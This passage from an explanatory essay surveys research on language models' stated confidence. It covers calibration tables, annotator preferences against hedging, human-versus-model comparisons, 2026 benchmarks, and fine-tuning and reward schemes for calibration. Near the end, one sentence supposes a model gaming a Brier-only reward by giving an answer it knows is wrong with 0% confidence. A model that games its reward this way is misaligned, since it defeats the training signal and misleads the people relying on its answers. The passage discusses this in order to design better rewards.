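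It is less clear that annotators dislike uncertainty itself. In the main experiment, hedged answers were wrong much more often than confident ones, so an annotator who cared only about accuracy would also have rejected more of them. The test of the reward model partly avoids this problem because the responses contained no answer, but the reward model could have learned from the annotators' choices that hedged answers are usually poor.

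### Whether the overconfidence comes from copying or post-training

If annotators caused all of the overconfidence, the stated confidence of base models should be well calibrated. Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues tested this on the six pairs of models whose answer probabilities they had measured. They showed each model a question with one of its four options as the proposed answer and asked how likely that answer was to be correct. They did this for every option, asking for confidence once as a percentage and once in words, from "very low" to "very high". The table gives calibration errors in percentage points.

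| Model | Percentage, base | Percentage, post-trained | Words, base | Words, post-trained |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Llama 3.1 (8B) | 35 | 51 | 32 | 44 |
| Llama 3.1 (70B) | 17 | 41 | 27 | 45 |
| Qwen3 (4B) | 45 | 65 | 41 | 54 |
| Qwen3 (30B) | 40 | 68 | 36 | 57 |
| Gemma 3 (4B) | 46 | 71 | 35 | 55 |
| Gemma 3 (27B) | 52 | 68 | 34 | 46 |

The same base models' answer probabilities were off by only 4 to 10 points. The percentages they stated were off by 39 points on average, and those stated by the post-trained versions by 61, so about two thirds of the error existed before post-training. Only a quarter of the options were correct, so underconfidence could account for at most 25 points of a model's error. Five of the six base models must therefore have been overconfident to some degree in the percentages they stated.

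These errors look worse than they would if the researchers had scored only the answers the model chose. A model that wrote "90%" for every option would have an error of 65 points here, even if it would pick the right option most of the time. The setup may also lead a base model to write high numbers. The answer printed after an exam question is usually correct, so a high number is a reasonable continuation even when the researchers have inserted a wrong answer.

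Both explanations are probably right, but they explain different findings. Copying explains why the numbers are round and why base models already state confidence badly. Annotators' preferences explain why models that once hedged stopped. The table also shows that post-training made the stated percentages worse for all six models, which copying alone doesn't explain.

Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues also found that post-trained models are more confident in answers that appear to be their own. They showed each model the same answer twice, once as its own reply and once as part of the user's message. On average, presenting the answer as the model's own raised confidence by 18 points when stated as a percentage and by 27 points when stated in words. For OpenAI's GPT-5.2, the increases were 11 and 22 points. The effect was just as clear with wrong answers, so presenting an answer as the user's usually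 improved calibration. The researchers suggest that a model treats having given an answer as evidence that it was confident in it.

### People and models on the same questions

Studies that ask people and models how confident they are in the same answers suggest that the two are fairly similar. *Metacognition and Uncertainty Communication in Humans and Large Language Models* (2025) reviews a 2024 study by Cash and others in which both tended to be overconfident. People and models were also about equally good at giving higher confidence to their right answers than to their wrong ones.

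*ConfidenceBench* (2026) compared models with a human tester on a small, private set of multiple-choice questions. Two models got a better Brier score than the tester. The best-calibrated model, Claude Opus 4.6, scored 0.103, and the worst, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, scored 0.367. One tester can't represent people in general, so the result shows only that some models can match an individual.

People did much better than GPT-4 in an early comparison, a forecasting tournament that ran from July to October 2023. Olli Järviniemi quoted the results in the comments on dynomight's post. On 23 yes-or-no questions about future events, GPT-4's average Brier score was 0.20 and the human crowd's was 0.07. GPT-4 did not do significantly better than answering 50% every time, which scores 0.25. But the crowd's forecast was the median of many people's forecasts, so an ordinary participant would probably have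 done worse than the crowd.

A model's stated confidence may also not be specific to that model. *LLMs Show No Signs Of Individuated Metacognition* (2026) found that a model's estimate of how difficult a question is predicts another model's performance about as well as its own. We would expect this if models learned from people's writing which questions are generally hard. Kadavath and colleagues had found a small amount of model-specific information in P(IK), but they had trained that output on the model's own successes and failures.

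### From GPT-4 to current models

The prediction-market test that started the LessWrong discussion measured the confidence that a post-trained model stated. In 2023, dynomight gave GPT-4 the text of 5,000 questions from Manifold, a site where people bet on future events, and prompted it to act as an expert forecaster and give a probability for each question. Events it rated 80% likely happened about 60–75% of the time, and events it rated 20% likely happened about 35–40% of the time.

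GPT-4's calibration was good for sports but very poor for questions about users' personal lives, such as whether the person asking would take a charity pledge by 1 July. GPT-4 had no way to know such things, but a calibrated forecaster would have given a probability close to how often such events happen. Some entries weren't real questions, such as "test question". dynomight also couldn't rule out that GPT-4 had seen some of the outcomes in training.

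Results from 2026 are more mixed. *Clean Scores, Buried Evidence, and Confident Wrong* (2026) tested models from six companies on answering questions from documents. GPT-5.6 Sol gave almost every answer a confidence between 90% and 100%. Answers in this range had an average confidence of 98.5% and were right 83% of the time when the evidence was easy to find, compared with 98.4% and 81% when it was buried. Claude Fable 5 used a wider range of confidence levels and was close to calibrated when the evidence was easy to find, but slightly overconfident when it was buried.

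Some models now state less confidence than their accuracy warrants. In *ConfidenceBench*, Claude Opus 4.6 was underconfident on all four types of question. Larger models and models that reasoned for longer generally did better, but newer models were not always better calibrated than older ones.

*Rethinking Verbalized Confidence for LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026) tested how well several generations of GPT, Claude and Gemini models judged whether a text was faithful to its source. The latest generation's judgements were more consistent with the models' stated confidence than those of earlier generations. This makes the confidence numbers more useful, but a model can be consistent and still be too confident.

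Models are still strongly overconfident on very hard problems. In *Does a Frontier Large Language Model Know What It Can Solve?*, Khaitan, Ortega and colleagues (2026) had ChatGPT 5.6 Sol Ultra choose 100 unsolved problems in geometric analysis, a branch of mathematics, that it gave itself at least a 50% chance of settling. It then stated a probability for each. These probabilities were far too high, although they tended to be higher for the problems it did solve. A calibrated model would settle at least half of the problems it gives 50% or more, even if it chose them itself.

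We can't tell from these studies how much calibration has improved since 2023, because GPT-4 was predicting events, whereas the newer models were answering exam questions, reading documents or proving theorems. But we can no longer assume that any chatbot's stated confidence is too high, since current models differ in both the size and the direction of the error.

### Teaching a model to state its own chances

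Predicting text doesn't make a language model's stated confidence calibrated, but researchers have shown that language models can learn to state it well. Vandeventer, Imrem and Wild (2026) conclude instead, in *Language Is an Insufficient Substrate for Quantitative Reasoning*, that calibration has to come from outside the model, because a language model "has learned how people express confidence, not how often they are right". All three work with a company, Duo Dimensio, and their paper argues for replacing language models with another kind of model for decisions based on numerical data.

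Sometimes a better prompt is enough to improve calibration. *Just Ask for Calibration* (Tian, Mitchell and colleagues, 2023) tested five post-trained models without further training. It compared their stated confidence with the share of ten sampled answers that had the same meaning. It also tested a prompt that asked for four guesses with a probability for each. The table shows GPT-4's calibration errors, on a scale from 0 to 1.

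| Questions | Agreement between samples | Stated confidence, one guess | Stated confidence, four guesses |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Trivia (TriviaQA) | 0.078 | 0.024 | 0.041 |
| Science exams (SciQ) | 0.219 | 0.201 | 0.056 |
| Common misconceptions (TruthfulQA) | 0.445 | 0.350 | 0.198 |

Asking the model for several guesses helped most on the harder sets. Tian and colleagues compare this to a finding from psychology that people become less overconfident when they consider other answers first. Reasoning step by step before giving a number did not help.

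Stated confidence did well here partly because RLHF tends to make a model's samples agree too much. But on the science questions, Claude 1's stated confidence with one guess was worse than agreement between its samples.

Lin and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-3 to state its confidence. Such training works only if the examples pair the model's own answers with numbers that reflect how often the model is right. For example, if a model gets 70% of some type of sum right, "70%" should follow its answers to those sums. Log loss still trains the model to imitate text, but that text now includes the model's actual accuracy.

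The task was elementary mathematics, with many types of problem that varied widely in difficulty for GPT-3. The model's stated confidence was poorly calibrated before fine-tuning and well calibrated afterward, and it stayed moderately calibrated when the type of question changed. Imitating people could not have produced this result, because GPT-3's strengths in mathematics were too different from people's.

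The researchers found that the model wasn't just converting its answer probabilities into words or relying only on superficial clues, such as the size of the numbers in a problem. They also found that GPT-3's internal representations of right and wrong answers were fairly well separated before the fine-tuning. They take this as tentative evidence that the model already had the information and learned to put it into words.

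Reinforcement learning can have the same effect if the reward depends on the stated number. Suppose a model's answer has a probability $p$ of being right and the model states a confidence of $r$. It earns 1 point for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, minus the Brier penalty for its stated confidence. Its average reward is

$$p-\bigl[p(1-r)^2+(1-p)r^2\bigr].$$

For a given answer, the expected reward is highest when the stated confidence $r$ equals the probability $p$ that the answer is right, because the Brier score is a proper scoring rule. A model that is right 70% of the time gets an average reward of 0.49 if it states 70%, and 0.40 if it always states 100%. If only right answers were rewarded, the average would be 0.70 in both cases, so training would not favour the accurate number.

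Awarding one point for a right answer also matters, because with only the Brier penalty, a model could get a perfect score by giving an answer it was sure was wrong and stating a confidence of 0%. With both parts, the highest expected reward for an answer that has probability $p$ of being right is $p^2$, so the model also gets a higher reward by choosing the answer most likely to be right.

*Metacognition in LLMs* (2026), a survey of how well models judge their own knowledge, reports that adding a reward for accurate self-assessment consistently improved how well models expressed uncertainty. A system prompt telling a model that it was good at judging its own knowledge also helped. The survey also describes evidence that long chains of reasoning can improve a model's answers while making it worse at judging them. Rewarding a model for better answers may therefore not be enough to improve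 its stated confidence.
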